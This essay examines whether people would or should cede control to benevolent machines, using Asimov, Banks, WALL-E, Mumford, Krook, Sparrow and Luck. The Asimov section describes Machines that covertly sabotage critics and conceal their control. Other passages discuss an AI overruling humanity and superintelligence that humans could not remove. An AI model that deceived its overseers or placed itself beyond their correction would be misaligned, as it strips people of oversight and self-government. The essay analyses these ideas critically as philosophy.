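Troynovant compares the humanoids' motto with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Asimov drew a much kinder future from this rule in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). In the story, set in 2052, computers called the Machines run the world economy, and COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"* lists unemployment, over-production and war among the evils that have disappeared. According to Asimov Reviews, people deliberately handed over the job long before the story begins because they had found the economy too difficult to manage. This looks like ordinary delegation, since human executives still give the orders and can ignore a Machine's advice.

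Then small errors appear. Deseret News (2026) describes the Machines as starting to glitch, and it seems that way to Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin thinks the errors are deliberate. They cost some members of a movement that opposes the Machines their positions. In her view, the Machines have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole, and have concluded that humanity would be harmed without them. They keep quiet about this because knowing it would hurt people's pride.

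The Erewhonians thought a slow change would spare people's sense of dignity, while Asimov's Machines spare it by hiding their control. Ignoring the Machines' advice doesn't weaken that control, because a Machine that expects an executive to disobey will allow for this in its next answer. People can overrule any single recommendation without changing where the Machines are taking the economy.

Byerley asks whether mankind has lost its say in its own future. As LitCharts' *The Evitable Conflict* paraphrases her, Calvin replies that humanity was always at the mercy of social and economic forces it didn't understand, and that the Machines do understand them. She has a point, since nobody steered the world economy into the slump of the 1930s. But the Machines, unlike a slump, identify their critics and arrange for them to lose their jobs. People can also study slumps and get better at preventing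 them, while it is hard to see how they could get better at resisting Machines that plan for their resistance.

Calvin can't prove her theory, because the Machines won't confirm it and each error could be either a malfunction or deliberate. Asimov's characters therefore have no way to find out whether they have ceded control.

### The case for the Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks thought that life under machine government could be very good. From 1987 he set a series of books in the Culture, an interstellar civilisation in which artificial intelligences called Minds run the starships and most of the large habitats. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes a people who live for three and a half to four centuries without hunger or inherited disease, and whose work is indistinguishable from a hobby. Nothing is compulsory and there are no laws. The usual penalty for bad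 manners is not being invited to parties, while a drone follows a murderer for the rest of his life to make sure he doesn't kill again.

Banks rejected the Erewhonians' reason for expecting kindness. His ships need no crew, and he described the status of the humans aboard as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The Minds are kind because of what they want. Other machines design them, within broad limits, to enjoy existence and to be curious about it. Banks argued only that it was "quite possible" such beings would agree to help the civilisation they came from.

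Banks had answers to some of the earlier writers' worries. Eliot's idle humans waste away, but Banks thought people hate feeling useless as much as they hate feeling exploited. Contact, the section of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, therefore does good works that everyone else can take vicarious pride in. Banks also gave people glands that release drugs on command, which resemble the soma that Huxley's Controllers hand out so that nobody complains. But he expected that a society in which most people chose to spend their time drugged would realise something was wrong and try to fix it.

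It is harder to say whether the Culture's people have ceded control. They have substantial powers. Anyone can call a vote on any issue, and every citizen has one vote. People can leave, although they lose the Culture's technology if they do, and a faction of ships and habitats once broke away rather than fight a war. But machines usually carry out the results of votes, with humans taking turns as liaison officers, and Banks admitted that a starship limits what its passengers can usefully vote for. He wrote that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova. Citizens who voted to dismiss the Minds would need the Minds to cooperate.

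Banks set a higher standard for real economies. He thought that planned economies on Earth had always lacked the "continual, intimate and decisive participation" of ordinary citizens in choosing their goals. The Culture's voters can participate whenever they like, but it is unclear whether they decide anything a Mind would seriously object to.

Banks also left out the part of the story that would show whether people chose to cede control to machines. The first ships and habitats banded together to stay independent of states and corporations, but he says only that the Culture's formation was more troubled than its later manner suggests, and that the story is too complicated to tell. In *Why the Culture Wins*, the philosopher Joseph Heath (2017) recalls a friend who began explaining the Culture by describing the street dogs of Thailand. She told him that any breed released there reverts to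 the same universal dog within a couple of generations. If societies turn into the Culture in the same way, they do so by drift rather than by choice.

In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, the critic Alan Jacobs calls the Culture's philosophy liberalism "as large as possible" and finds dark places and puzzles in it. Banks was aware of at least some of them. The main character of the first Culture novel, *Consider Phlebas* (1987), fights for the Culture's enemies because he objects to a society run by machines. Banks also doubted that humans could manage anything similar. The Culture's humanoids seem to show no real greed, paranoia, stupidity, fanaticism or bigotry, and he joked that readers who could accept that would find the physics behind his starships even harder to believe.

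### A switch that still works

In Andrew Stanton's animated film *WALL-E* (2008), the surviving humans live on a starship, where they ride in floating chairs while robots bring them food and entertainment. Their ancestors boarded for a five-year cruise while other robots cleaned up the Earth. Seven hundred years later, the autopilot still keeps them from going home, because the head of the company that ran the cruise secretly ordered it never to return. The original passengers therefore agreed only to a temporary trip, which a human made permanent without telling them.

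Stanton disagrees with Forster about the damage comfort does. When the captain learns that plants can grow on Earth again, he struggles to his feet and switches off the autopilot by hand. He has no practice at walking or commanding, but the switch still works and the ship's computer can teach him about farming. The passengers had become extremely dependent without quite ceding control, and Stanton gives them a far easier recovery than they could have expected.

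### What a story can show

Fiction can separate things that would probably arrive together in real life. Forster's Machine breaks down and Williamson's humanoids never do, so a reader who dislikes both arrangements learns that she is worried about more than reliability. If she would happily move to the Culture, she probably objects to compulsion more than to machines being in charge. Philosophers use thought experiments in the same way, to reveal assumptions that people didn't know they were making.

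Readers who are horrified by Vashti's life see it from outside, with the author pointing out what people who live that way have lost, but Vashti has no such view of her own room. Readers' horror is therefore poor evidence of what they would do if they had grown up there, or if that way of life had reached them one convenient step at a time.

Stories also contain more objectors than we should expect in real life. Kuno, the Savage, Underhill and Byerley are there partly because a plot needs someone to be uneasy. The writer also decides what options the objectors have. In a 1946 foreword, Huxley said the most serious defect of *Brave New World* was that he had offered the Savage only two options, the World State and the reservation. He said that if he rewrote the book, he would add a third, a sane community of people who had left the World State.

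Some of these writers were also trying to persuade. Forster later described his story as a reaction to one of H. G. Wells's earlier utopias. Banks opened his discussion of economics by stating his conviction that planning could beat the market, and Jude Roberts, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the Culture, says Banks used the books as "a political platform and an ethical playground". This doesn't make their arguments worse, but we can't treat their plots as disinterested guesses about what would happen.

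Details can make a guess seem more probable than it is, and a novel adds hundreds of them. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between Washington and Moscow than other forecasters gave to such a break for any reason. The first can't be more likely than the second, since it is one way the second could happen.

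Readers' sense of what is plausible also changes with the world around them. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books*, critics mostly ignored "The Machine Stops" or treated it as a youthful folly for much of the twentieth century, but the story's world now seems unsettlingly like our own. Forster predicted the technology well, and Vashti's devices resemble the ones we use for video calls. But that doesn't confirm his claim that people would let someone abolish the respirators.

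Eliot raised the same difficulty at the end of her dialogue. Trost angrily denies that the narrator's premises are his, and the narrator agrees that nobody really holds them. He compares such premises to walking on one's head for a show, and real belief to running away from an explosion or walking fast to catch a train.

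## The view that comfort works as a bribe

Eliot's narrator predicted the end of humanity without really believing in it. Several social critics have seriously warned that people in their own societies would give up control of their lives for comfort and get too little in return.

### Two arguments older than machine rule

In *Democracy in America* (1840), the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville feared that democracies would fall under a new kind of rule that the words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not describe. He imagined people absorbed in small pleasures and private friendships, and above them a government that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would look after their security, manage their main concerns and direct their industry. He compared it to a parent who keeps children from ever growing up.

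Tocqueville thought people would put up with this because they want both to be led and to be free, and elections let them feel that they are both. They console themselves that they chose their guardians. He preferred an elected guardian to an unelected one, but he doubted that elections could keep people free for long. He was inclined to think freedom less necessary in great matters than in small ones, because being controlled in small matters every day gradually breaks people's habit of using their own will. He thought people who had lost that habit would choose their rulers badly. He expected such a system to be short-lived, with the nation either creating freer institutions or submitting to a single master.

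In *The Grand Inquisitor*, a chapter of Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov tells his brother Alyosha a story in which Christ returns to sixteenth-century Seville and the head of the Inquisition has him arrested. Christ had earlier refused the devil's suggestion that he turn stones into bread, because people bribed with bread would not be following him freely. The Inquisitor tells Christ this was a mistake, because people will eventually give up their freedom to whoever feeds them and say, "Enslave, but feed us!"

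He gives two reasons. Free people will never share bread fairly, so they can't have both freedom and enough for everyone. They also find it a torment to decide for themselves what is right, and would gladly let someone else decide even if they had plenty to eat. The councillors in the imaginary town felt a mild form of this relief when the budget software spared them blame.

The Inquisitor admits that bread is not enough, because people will abandon it to follow anyone who wins over their conscience. So rulers, he says, also need miracle, mystery and authority. They must lie about whose name they rule in, so their subjects don't understand the arrangement and can't consent to it. Alyosha calls the argument absurd, and the Inquisitor, as one of the rulers, has an obvious interest in believing that people are too weak for freedom.

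### Mumford's bargain

The American critic Lewis Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, made the argument about machinery. By "technics" he meant tools and the way people organise themselves to use them. Democratic technics are small-scale and depend on human skill, and the farmer or craftsman stays in charge even when he uses a machine. Authoritarian technics are large, powerful and centrally directed. Mumford traced them to the fourth millennium BC, when kings began to organise thousands of people into labour gangs, armies and bureaucracies, which he regarded as machines with human parts.

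The early systems relied on forced labour and slavery, and Mumford thought they were weaker than they looked. Farming villages resisted them, and the Roman Empire found it practical to leave villages much local autonomy once it had collected its taxes. A single break in the chain of command could halt a whole operation. The people in these systems also had purposes of their own and sometimes disobeyed. In Mumford's view, automation has removed this weakness because automatic machines have no purposes that conflict with the system's.

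Mumford argued that the citizens of a democracy go along with such a system because modern technics have adopted one democratic principle, that everyone should have a share in the goods. Ordinary people can now have food, housing, fast transport, medical care, entertainment and education in quantities that even a small minority could hardly have had before. Mumford called this a "magnificent bribe". People who receive so much of what democracy promised them may stop demanding the rest, such as governing themselves and being safe from arbitrary control. Comfort thus secures the obedience that kings needed force to get, although Mumford allowed that even the ancient systems may have been welcome at home because they produced so much food.

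To receive the bribe, people must ask for nothing that the system doesn't provide and take everything it does provide, in quantities that suit the system rather than themselves. Under the first condition, a woman may be able to choose among forty models of car but not a city where she doesn't need one. Mumford later described the pressure to meet the second condition as social, since nobody has to buy a television. The historian Zachary Loeb, in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, quotes Mumford's book *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), which says that such a society treats restraint and selectivity as vices and living independently of the system as a form of sabotage.

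"Once one opts for the system," Mumford wrote in 1964, "no further choice remains." He said little about how the choice disappears, but cars suggest one way. The first families in a town to buy cars gain a great deal and take nothing from anyone. When most families have them, shops move to the ring road and the bus company cuts its routes. Even a family that would rather walk can then no longer manage without driving, although each buyer accepted the bargain only for herself.

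Mumford's own examples suggest that some choice remains. He thought that childbirth was already moving away from rigid hospital routine and giving mothers back some initiative, and that people could redesign their cities for walkers. He also wrote that the astronaut John Glenn barely saved his own life by taking over when his automatic controls malfunctioned. Glenn could do this because he knew how to fly the capsule. People who had never learned to do without their machines would be worse off, as Forster had imagined.

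Mumford called his essay a warning, not a prediction. He wanted people to cut the system back until it allowed for human alternatives. Otherwise, he wrote, they might be driven to more drastic measures than Butler had suggested in *Erewhon*.

In *One-Dimensional Man*, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1964) described advanced industrial society as a "comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom". He was more hopeful than Mumford about large-scale technology, and thought that central control of production could free people from drudgery if it served their vital needs. But he thought existing societies also gave people "false" needs, which serve the interests of those who dominate them. These included most of the wish to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest. In his view, satisfying these needs stops people from noticing what is wrong, and because they live better than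 before, they see no reason to want a different kind of society. Marcuse's citizen hardly notices the loss that Mumford's accepts in exchange for goods, because she no longer has the wants that would have made her object, an effect that Huxley's Controllers produced deliberately.

### Whether the goods are a bribe or a price

Mumford imagined a defender of the system asking whether giving up control for comfort isn't a fair bargain. The goods are real, and we don't usually call it bribery when a baker sells bread.

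In *The Magnificent Bribe*, an essay in the magazine Real Life, Loeb defends Mumford by arguing that the value of the goods doesn't count against his view, because nobody accepts a bribe that isn't worth having. Mumford rode in cars, flew on planes and talked to friends on the telephone, and he thought it wrong to reject refrigerators and washing machines out of hand. He objected to people treating these goods as gifts when they were part of a deal.

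Giving up control in exchange for comfort isn't necessarily corrupt. An official who takes a bribe sells a judgement that she owes to other people, but someone who gives up some of her independence for a washing machine may be selling only what belongs to her. "Bribe" fits better when people give up their part in governing. If a voter stops caring who controls the electricity supply because her bills are low, she neglects something that her neighbours and their children also depend on.

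It also matters whether people could have the goods without giving up control. The Inquisitor says they can't, because free people will never share fairly. Mumford says they can keep the genuine advantages of modern technics if they will gladly accept a smaller quantity of goods. A hungry person would be reasonable to give up freedom if the Inquisitor is right that there is no other way to get food, but if Mumford is right, people are giving up more control than they need to. Mumford doesn't estimate how much they would have to do without, though, and giving up a few gadgets to keep control would be much easier than giving up antibiotics. Even Marcuse says that the needs for food, clothing and lodging have an unqualified claim to be met.

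### An offer that nobody made

A bribe normally requires someone to offer it, but Mumford denied that such a person existed. He thought authority now lay in the system itself, and that even its managers and scientists were trapped in it. No one showed the public the whole bargain and asked them to decide.

In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued instead that people suffer from "technological somnambulism". According to boundary 2's review of the book, he thought that technology had rarely seemed a serious topic for philosophy, and that many people "willingly sleepwalk" while it changes the world around them. They ask whether a new machine is useful or dangerous but forget to ask how it will reorganise their lives. Winner attributed this partly to the belief that tools are neutral and partly to the belief that technical change is inevitable. According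 to the lecture notes *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, he rejected the second belief because it ignores the genuine choices that come up along the way.

If Winner is right, people may never have weighed control against comfort, so we can't infer from their behaviour that they would choose comfort if they did. The remedy would be different too. Turning down a bribe means going without something you want, but sleepwalkers might only need to notice that they have a choice, and some of the arrangements they would prefer might require them to give up very little.

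Mumford's defenders can reply that people do receive offers, only in small pieces. Loeb mentions the "I agree" button that people click without reading the terms of service. Each click does accept one product, but it doesn't show whether the person would accept the whole offer, so the overall loss of control looks more like drift than consent.

The two accounts also overlap. Loeb quotes Winner as saying that the consensus seems to be that people "love a life of high consumption" and tremble at the thought that it might end, and he calls this the essence of the bribe. Mumford thought the bribe worked together with a myth that the machine was irresistible and would turn out to be good for anyone who didn't oppose it. This myth resembles the belief in inevitability that Winner blamed for the sleepwalking. Comfort gives people little reason to question such a belief, which in turn gives them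 little reason to refuse comfort.

### Who knows what people need

Critics of the bribe also seem to claim that they know people's interests better than those people do. A man who loves his car and his television may reasonably ask what entitles Marcuse to call his needs false.

Marcuse saw the problem and answered that no tribunal could have the authority to decide, so individuals must judge their own needs. But he counted their answers only if they were free from indoctrination and manipulation. This makes his view very hard to test, because he can treat reports of unhappiness as confirmation and attribute reports of happiness to manipulation. He answers the objection that he overrates the power of the media by saying that the conditioning started long before radio and television, which makes the evidence even harder to obtain.

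An easier test would be whether people still endorse a want after living without the thing for a while, or after learning how they came to want it. If a man gives up television for a year and gladly goes back to it, that is some evidence that the need is his own.

The bribe argument can be made without relying on false needs. Tocqueville worried mainly that people would lose faculties they no longer used, and outsiders can check for that without judging anyone's happiness, for example by asking whether the town's staff can still draw up a budget. Mumford wanted people to weigh the drawbacks and keep other ways of living open, which a person can support without claiming to know which way is best. These versions leave open whether contented people who can no longer change their situation are unfree, and defenders of kind machine rule have their own answer to that question.

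### From bribe to blackmail

Loeb thinks that the bribe has largely succeeded and that something harsher, which he calls "megatechnic blackmail", now keeps people from leaving. People accept a new device or service because they expect to gain from it, and by the time they learn its disadvantages, they have too much to lose by giving it up. In his example, a society is already saturated with Facebook, so someone who joins a social network has little to gain, but someone who leaves may no longer know what is going on around her.

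Loeb draws on three scholars who studied life online. José van Dijck concluded that opting out of social media is hardly an option, because "the norm is stronger than the law". Laura Portwood-Stacer studied people who stay off Facebook and called this a privilege that not everyone has. Sherry Turkle interviewed young people, many of whom said that smartphones and social media had brought a fear of missing out into their friendships. In the Real Life essay, Loeb adds that former luxuries have become necessities, and that many people now need a computer and the internet.

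"Blackmail" may be the wrong word, because a blackmailer makes a threat. A woman who leaves a network can lose touch with the friends who stay on it, even if the company never threatened her. She is dependent on the network, and this dependence can arise without anyone planning it, although companies profit from it. The research shows that people lose something by leaving and that some can bear the loss more easily than others, but it doesn't show that people can't leave.

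Loeb's argument still affects how we should interpret the evidence, because some people who use a service may prefer to leave it. Their reasons for joining, when it was still easy to refuse, would be better evidence than their continued use. His argument also makes the prediction depend less on greed or laziness, because a system that people joined for its comforts could keep them after they stopped enjoying those comforts.

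### Advanced AI and the "happy slaves"

In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), Joshua Krook applies the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of human tasks by itself. He assumes that the AGI is far more intelligent than people and acts in humanity's best interests. It could then choose people's jobs, partners and dinners better than they could. They would have to either keep deciding for themselves and live worse, or follow its advice and lose their freedom. Krook expects them to follow the advice and become "happy slaves". As they stopped making decisions, they would also lose the ability to make them, so the loss of freedom would be hard to reverse.

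The phrase comes from the defence of American slavery. In the 1850s George Fitzhugh and James Henry Hammond claimed that the slaves of the South were happy, as if shelter and food made up for their captivity. Krook answers with Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. His account is a good reason to distrust what masters say about the people they control. But it doesn't help us decide whether happiness could make up for lost freedom, because Douglass argues that the slaves were unhappy. They hadn't traded their freedom for comfort either, since their masters held them by force. Krook explicitly assumes that no reward can compensate for the loss of autonomy, so a reader who doubts this will need another argument.

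His other comparison is with conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian the power to run someone's life. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, with her father controlling her money, work and daily schedule. Krook uses her case to show how it feels when someone else makes all the decisions. It does that well, but it is poor evidence that people would accept an AGI running their lives. A court imposed the conservatorship on Spears, she told a judge that she wanted her life back, and her fans campaigned for her release.

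Krook says recent trends suggest that we are "all too eager to give up liberty for the ...". He cites nothing for this at that point, but later he lists many ways in which people already let machines decide things. Spotify, Netflix and Amazon choose what to show their customers. Bumble's chief executive has considered letting chatbots date one another to find out whether their owners are compatible, and Tinder is testing a service that picks matches without any swiping. People ask chatbots about their health and their legal problems, and in one study 23.1% of students reported having ChatGPT draft assignments.

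These examples show that people like help, some of them a great deal. To show that they are eager to give up liberty, we would need cases in which they knew they were losing control, had a good alternative and went ahead anyway. Someone who plays a song that Spotify suggests can play a different one. The dating examples mostly describe companies' plans, and they show that users are tired of swiping, not that they want a machine to choose their partners. Another study that Krook cites found that students used ChatGPT more when short of time or overloaded with work, which sounds more like pressure than eagerness.

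Some of Krook's evidence points against his view. In one of two studies of legal advice that he co-wrote, people preferred a chatbot's advice to a lawyer's, but they were still free to ignore it. In the other, people were willing to rely on a chatbot for questions about property, tax, tenancy and traffic law, but not for divorce or civil proceedings, which Krook suggests may be more personal. If so, people were keeping the decisions they cared about most away from the chatbot. On a forum for users of the companion chatbot Replika, one person reported making decisions with it, from trivial to complex, while others said they consulted it only when little was at stake. Krook also quotes Jack Conte, the head of the membership platform Patreon, who complains that social media platforms now override their users' choices by ignoring the accounts they follow.

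Krook has somewhat better evidence that people could lose the skills they hand over. He cites a survey by Microsoft researchers of 319 people who use generative AI at work, in which those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey relied on self-reports, and it can't show that using AI made anyone worse at thinking. But if skills do fade this way, people could lose their liberty without being eager to give it up.

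## The view that kind machine rule would be worth accepting

Many people would dispute Krook's assumption that no reward could make up for lost autonomy, and some think humanity would be right to let machines govern if they did it kindly and well. Their case depends on comparing machine rule with the way most people live now, rather than with an ideal of self-government that few have ever enjoyed.

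### How much there is to lose

Most people already live under powers they can barely influence. A single vote almost never changes the result of a national election. Unelected central bankers set interest rates, and an employer on another continent can close a factory. People under a dictator may not even have a vote that counts. A tenant farmer in a country run by its army has to obey a landlord and a general, neither of whom answers to her, and a kind machine would at least treat her better.

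A wiser ruler could also do a lot of good. Human governments start wars, let preventable diseases spread and neglect people who can't reward them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate when following its orders helps people do what they already have good reason to do. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that people don't need to understand the authority's reasoning for this, as long as they can judge its record. A patient can sensibly take her doctor's pills without knowing any chemistry if she sees that the doctor's other patients recover. A machine government might earn its authority in the same way.

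People may also value control mostly for what it gets them. Someone who insists on a say in her pension fund is usually afraid that the managers will lose her money. If she could be sure they wouldn't, she might gladly stop attending meetings. Similarly, people have often demanded the vote because those in power ignored them, and a government that never ignored anyone would remove much of that reason. How many people value control for its own sake is an empirical question, but those who do could still choose their friends, hobbies and beliefs under a kind machine.

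Refusing machine rule would also cause harm, much of it to people other than those who refuse. If machine management could end malaria, then citizens of rich countries who rejected it to protect their own autonomy would also be deciding for parents elsewhere whose children will die of the disease. Opponents of machine rule find this hard to answer, because they can't say that everyone harmed by the refusal has agreed to it.

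The argument about small influence is weaker. One voter can't remove a government, but voters together can, and they would lose that power under permanent machine rule even if no single voter noticed the difference. Central banks are also a weak precedent. Rost argues that delegation to them works because a legislature can watch what the bank does, judge its performance and take the power back. Raz's theory has a similar limit, since it applies only where people can judge how well the authority performs. A patient knows whether she has recovered, but she would find it much harder to tell whether a machine had chosen the best future for her country.

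The case is therefore strongest for people like the tenant farmer, who have no share in collective control. She would give up little except the chance that she or her children will one day govern themselves. That chance is still worth something, since many dictatorships have ended.

### The family pet

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, has argued more bluntly than most that people would be happy to be looked after by machines. At a technology conference in Austin, Texas, in June 2015, he said that people want to "be the family pet and be taken care of all the time" (ITPro, *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*). He added that he had started feeding his dog steak and chicken every night, on the principle of treating others as he would want to be treated. According to Fortune (2015), he expected robots to be in charge in hundreds of years. The idea had scared him at first,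 but he now found it comforting and thought it would "turn out really good for humans". Griffin (2015) was headlined as a warning, *Robots will make us into their pets, warns Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak*, although Wozniak seems to have welcomed the prospect.

Wozniak thought robots would be kind because they would be clever enough to realise that they need us. Butler's Erewhonians had said much the same, but Eliot's narrator had already explained why better machines might need people less. The example of Wozniak's dog also shows, perhaps unintentionally, that a pet's comfort depends on its owner's opinions. The dog eats steak because of an idea Wozniak had about robots, and it could go back to ordinary dog food if he changed his mind about them, as he had already done once.

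Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, is supposed to have made a similar remark 45 years earlier. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a Stanford robot, quotes him as saying, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." People often repeat the line without its context, which was a warning. Darrach had just described a computer that runs the economy or the nuclear defences and comes to rank its own efficiency above its ethical duties. Minsky then says that once computers got control, we might never get it back and would survive "at their sufferance". He and his colleague Seymour Papert wanted people to solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of anything essential, and becoming pets was what might happen, with luck, if people failed to do so.

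Minsky may not have said the line about pets. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts, gives reasons to distrust Darrach's article. Bert Raphael, a leader of the robot project, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations attributed to him. He specifically denied having predicted a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, and later said Darrach had made that up. But Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal, so we don't know whether Minsky also denied the line about pets there. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* gives a gloomier version, in which Minsky said in 1967 that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets".

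### Why kindness might not be enough

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people shouldn't want to be pets even if Wozniak is right about how well the robots would treat them. He relies on the republican theory of freedom, which has nothing to do with the American party. Its best-known modern defender, Philip Pettit, holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it

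1. is able to interfere with the other party,
2. can do so arbitrarily, and
3. could thereby affect at least some of the choices open to that party.

The first part concerns what the powerful party could do, even if it never does it. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) gives the standard example of a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave is still likely to arrange his life to suit his master, because he knows what could happen if he didn't. The second part separates masters from legitimate governments. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the party that interferes to respect the interests and opinions of those affected. A tax office interferes with people, but it doesn't dominate them if it acts under laws that they control. The third part means that domination can be limited to some areas of life, as when an employer controls his workers' hours but not their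 religion.

The rival view, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, is that people are free as long as nobody actually obstructs them. By that standard, a kind enough machine might leave its subjects almost completely free. Much of the disagreement about kind machine rule is therefore about whether an unused power makes people less free. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend versions of the negative view, think this depends on how likely the power is to be used. If they are right, a machine that was almost certain never to abuse its position would take away very little freedom.

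Sparrow considers the reply that a friendly AI would interfere only when it was in people's interests. He answers that a dictator who does this is still a dictator. In his view, power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must justify what they do in terms that citizens accept, and must lose their power if citizens remain unconvinced. Citizens therefore need to be able to contest decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow the government.

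A superintelligent AI might meet the first condition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that AI could find out what people want and bring it about, and Sparrow compares this to an executive that carries out the wishes of a legislature. The second condition seems much harder to meet, since people who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. If they are right, people could complain to the AI but could not remove it.

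Sparrow admits that an AI that would never want to harm people pushes republican intuitions about freedom to their limits, but he thinks people would still be unfree if it could harm them should it ever want to. They would be free only if it could not act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with such a limit would count as a real agent. He also fears that permanently fixing its motives would lock in any mistake it had made about people's interests.

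He adds what Pettit calls the "eyeball test". Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, even if some are much richer than others. People who lived under a superintelligent AI would know that they survived only because it let them, and would have a strong incentive to please it, as dogs and cats please us to be fed.

The test works well for people like Williamson's Underhill, who knows what the humanoids will do if he looks unhappy, but less well for people who have never had reason to be afraid. Sparrow assumes that people usually have an accurate sense of their relationships with others, but after three centuries of excellent treatment, people might feel at ease with a machine they could not remove. They would then pass the test but, on Pettit's definition, still be dominated.

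Sparrow doesn't claim that freedom outweighs everything else, and he allows that there could be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. He says the benefits would have to be spectacular, and that people should see the prospect as a threat rather than a promise. He has shown that kind machine rule has a drawback its defenders often leave out, but not that this drawback outweighs the benefit to the parents whose children would otherwise die of malaria.

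### A good God and a good machine

Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument proves too much. He sets it out roughly as follows:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.
4. Therefore, we should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

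The third premise depends on two further claims:

5. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should not want anything to exist that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
6. A friendly superintelligent AI could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.

Luck then replaces the AI in the argument with God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne infers from these attributes that God is perfectly good. The conclusion becomes that we should not want a good God to exist. Luck expects this to trouble people he calls pro-theists, who would like God to exist whether or not they believe he does.

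The parallel with God holds for each of Sparrow's points. People have no control over God, however good he is, just as they have none over a benevolent dictator. They can't overthrow God or look him in the eye as equals. A defender of Sparrow can't reply that God is a real agent and a machine with built-in motives isn't, because a perfectly good God can't have immoral desires either. Luck adds that most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and that nobody thinks this makes us less capable of acting. Believers have often accepted that God is their master. Pettit calls a master a *dominus*, the word the Latin Bible uses for the Lord.

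Some people would accept that we shouldn't want God to exist. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God. Luck's argument gives such people no reason to change their minds about machines. It applies only to people who would welcome God's rule but reject a machine's because it would dominate them.

Even those people can point to important differences between God and a machine ruler. Swinburne defines God as good, but a machine would be good only if its makers had succeeded, and people would have to decide whether to trust it without being sure. People also don't choose whether God exists, so a woman can be glad that there is a God and still object when her neighbours build a new ruler for her without asking. Luck's version of God might never intervene in the world, in which case people would have to keep running their own affairs and would keep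 the skills to do it. The machines in this debate would make decisions about work, consumption and government every day.

Luck sets some of these differences aside because he asks only about the best case. He has a good reason to, since if the best possible outcome of building superintelligent AI is a bad one, we don't need to know the odds of the others. He compares this to a plane on which the best outcome is a hijacking that everyone survives, which nobody would need statistics to decide against boarding.

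The comparison with God may also affect what people would accept, whether or not they should. Luck cites a 2023 study in which Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright reported that thinking about God made people more accepting of AI in decision-making.

### How much freedom is best

Luck's own solution is to change the first premise. He imagines a future in which a friendly AI helps people develop technologies that transform them and make them decadent. To protect their life of luxury, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten it. If the AI can't act against human interests, people destroy or dominate all sentient life, but if it can, it stops them. The second future is better all things considered, although the AI in it dominates humanity.

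Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom rather than the greatest possible freedom. By this he means as much freedom as we can have while leaving a good ruler able to interfere when it is right to do so. The ruler would have to count the loss of freedom as a harm each time. For example, he thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one who burns a child with a cigarette.

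These examples support a much narrower power than machine management. The AI in the story protects aliens from people, and the person who stops the cruel parent protects a child. Most defenders of individual liberty already accept interference to prevent serious harm to others, and a machine that stopped massacres and otherwise left people alone would do only that. Letting it run the economy or choose people's jobs would need a different justification, because it would mostly be overruling the same people it was protecting.

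A republican could add that police can stop a violent parent without dominating anyone, because they act under laws that citizens can change. That answer fails in Luck's story, where the citizens all support the atrocity. If we think the AI should stop them anyway, we accept that domination is sometimes justified. But in this imagined case we assume that everyone is wrong and the machine is right, and in real life people might disagree about whether the people or the machine had been corrupted.

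Luck also compares the AI to a parent. The philosopher Anca Gheaus has argued that parents can't care for children properly, or be close to them, without some power that the children don't control. She therefore favours the arrangement for raising children that dominates them least while still meeting such needs. Luck uses this to show that domination can be permissible. But children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and he does not claim that humanity is too immature to govern itself.

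The comparison also fails because good parents prepare their children to do without them, and their power ends when the children grow up. People ruled by a machine that was always cleverer than them might never reach the equivalent of adulthood, and they would move further from it if they lost the skills of government. Tocqueville feared the same of the mild despotism he described. Luck says he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate people, but he hopes he wouldn't begrudge its existence if it were.

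### Could machine rule make people freer?

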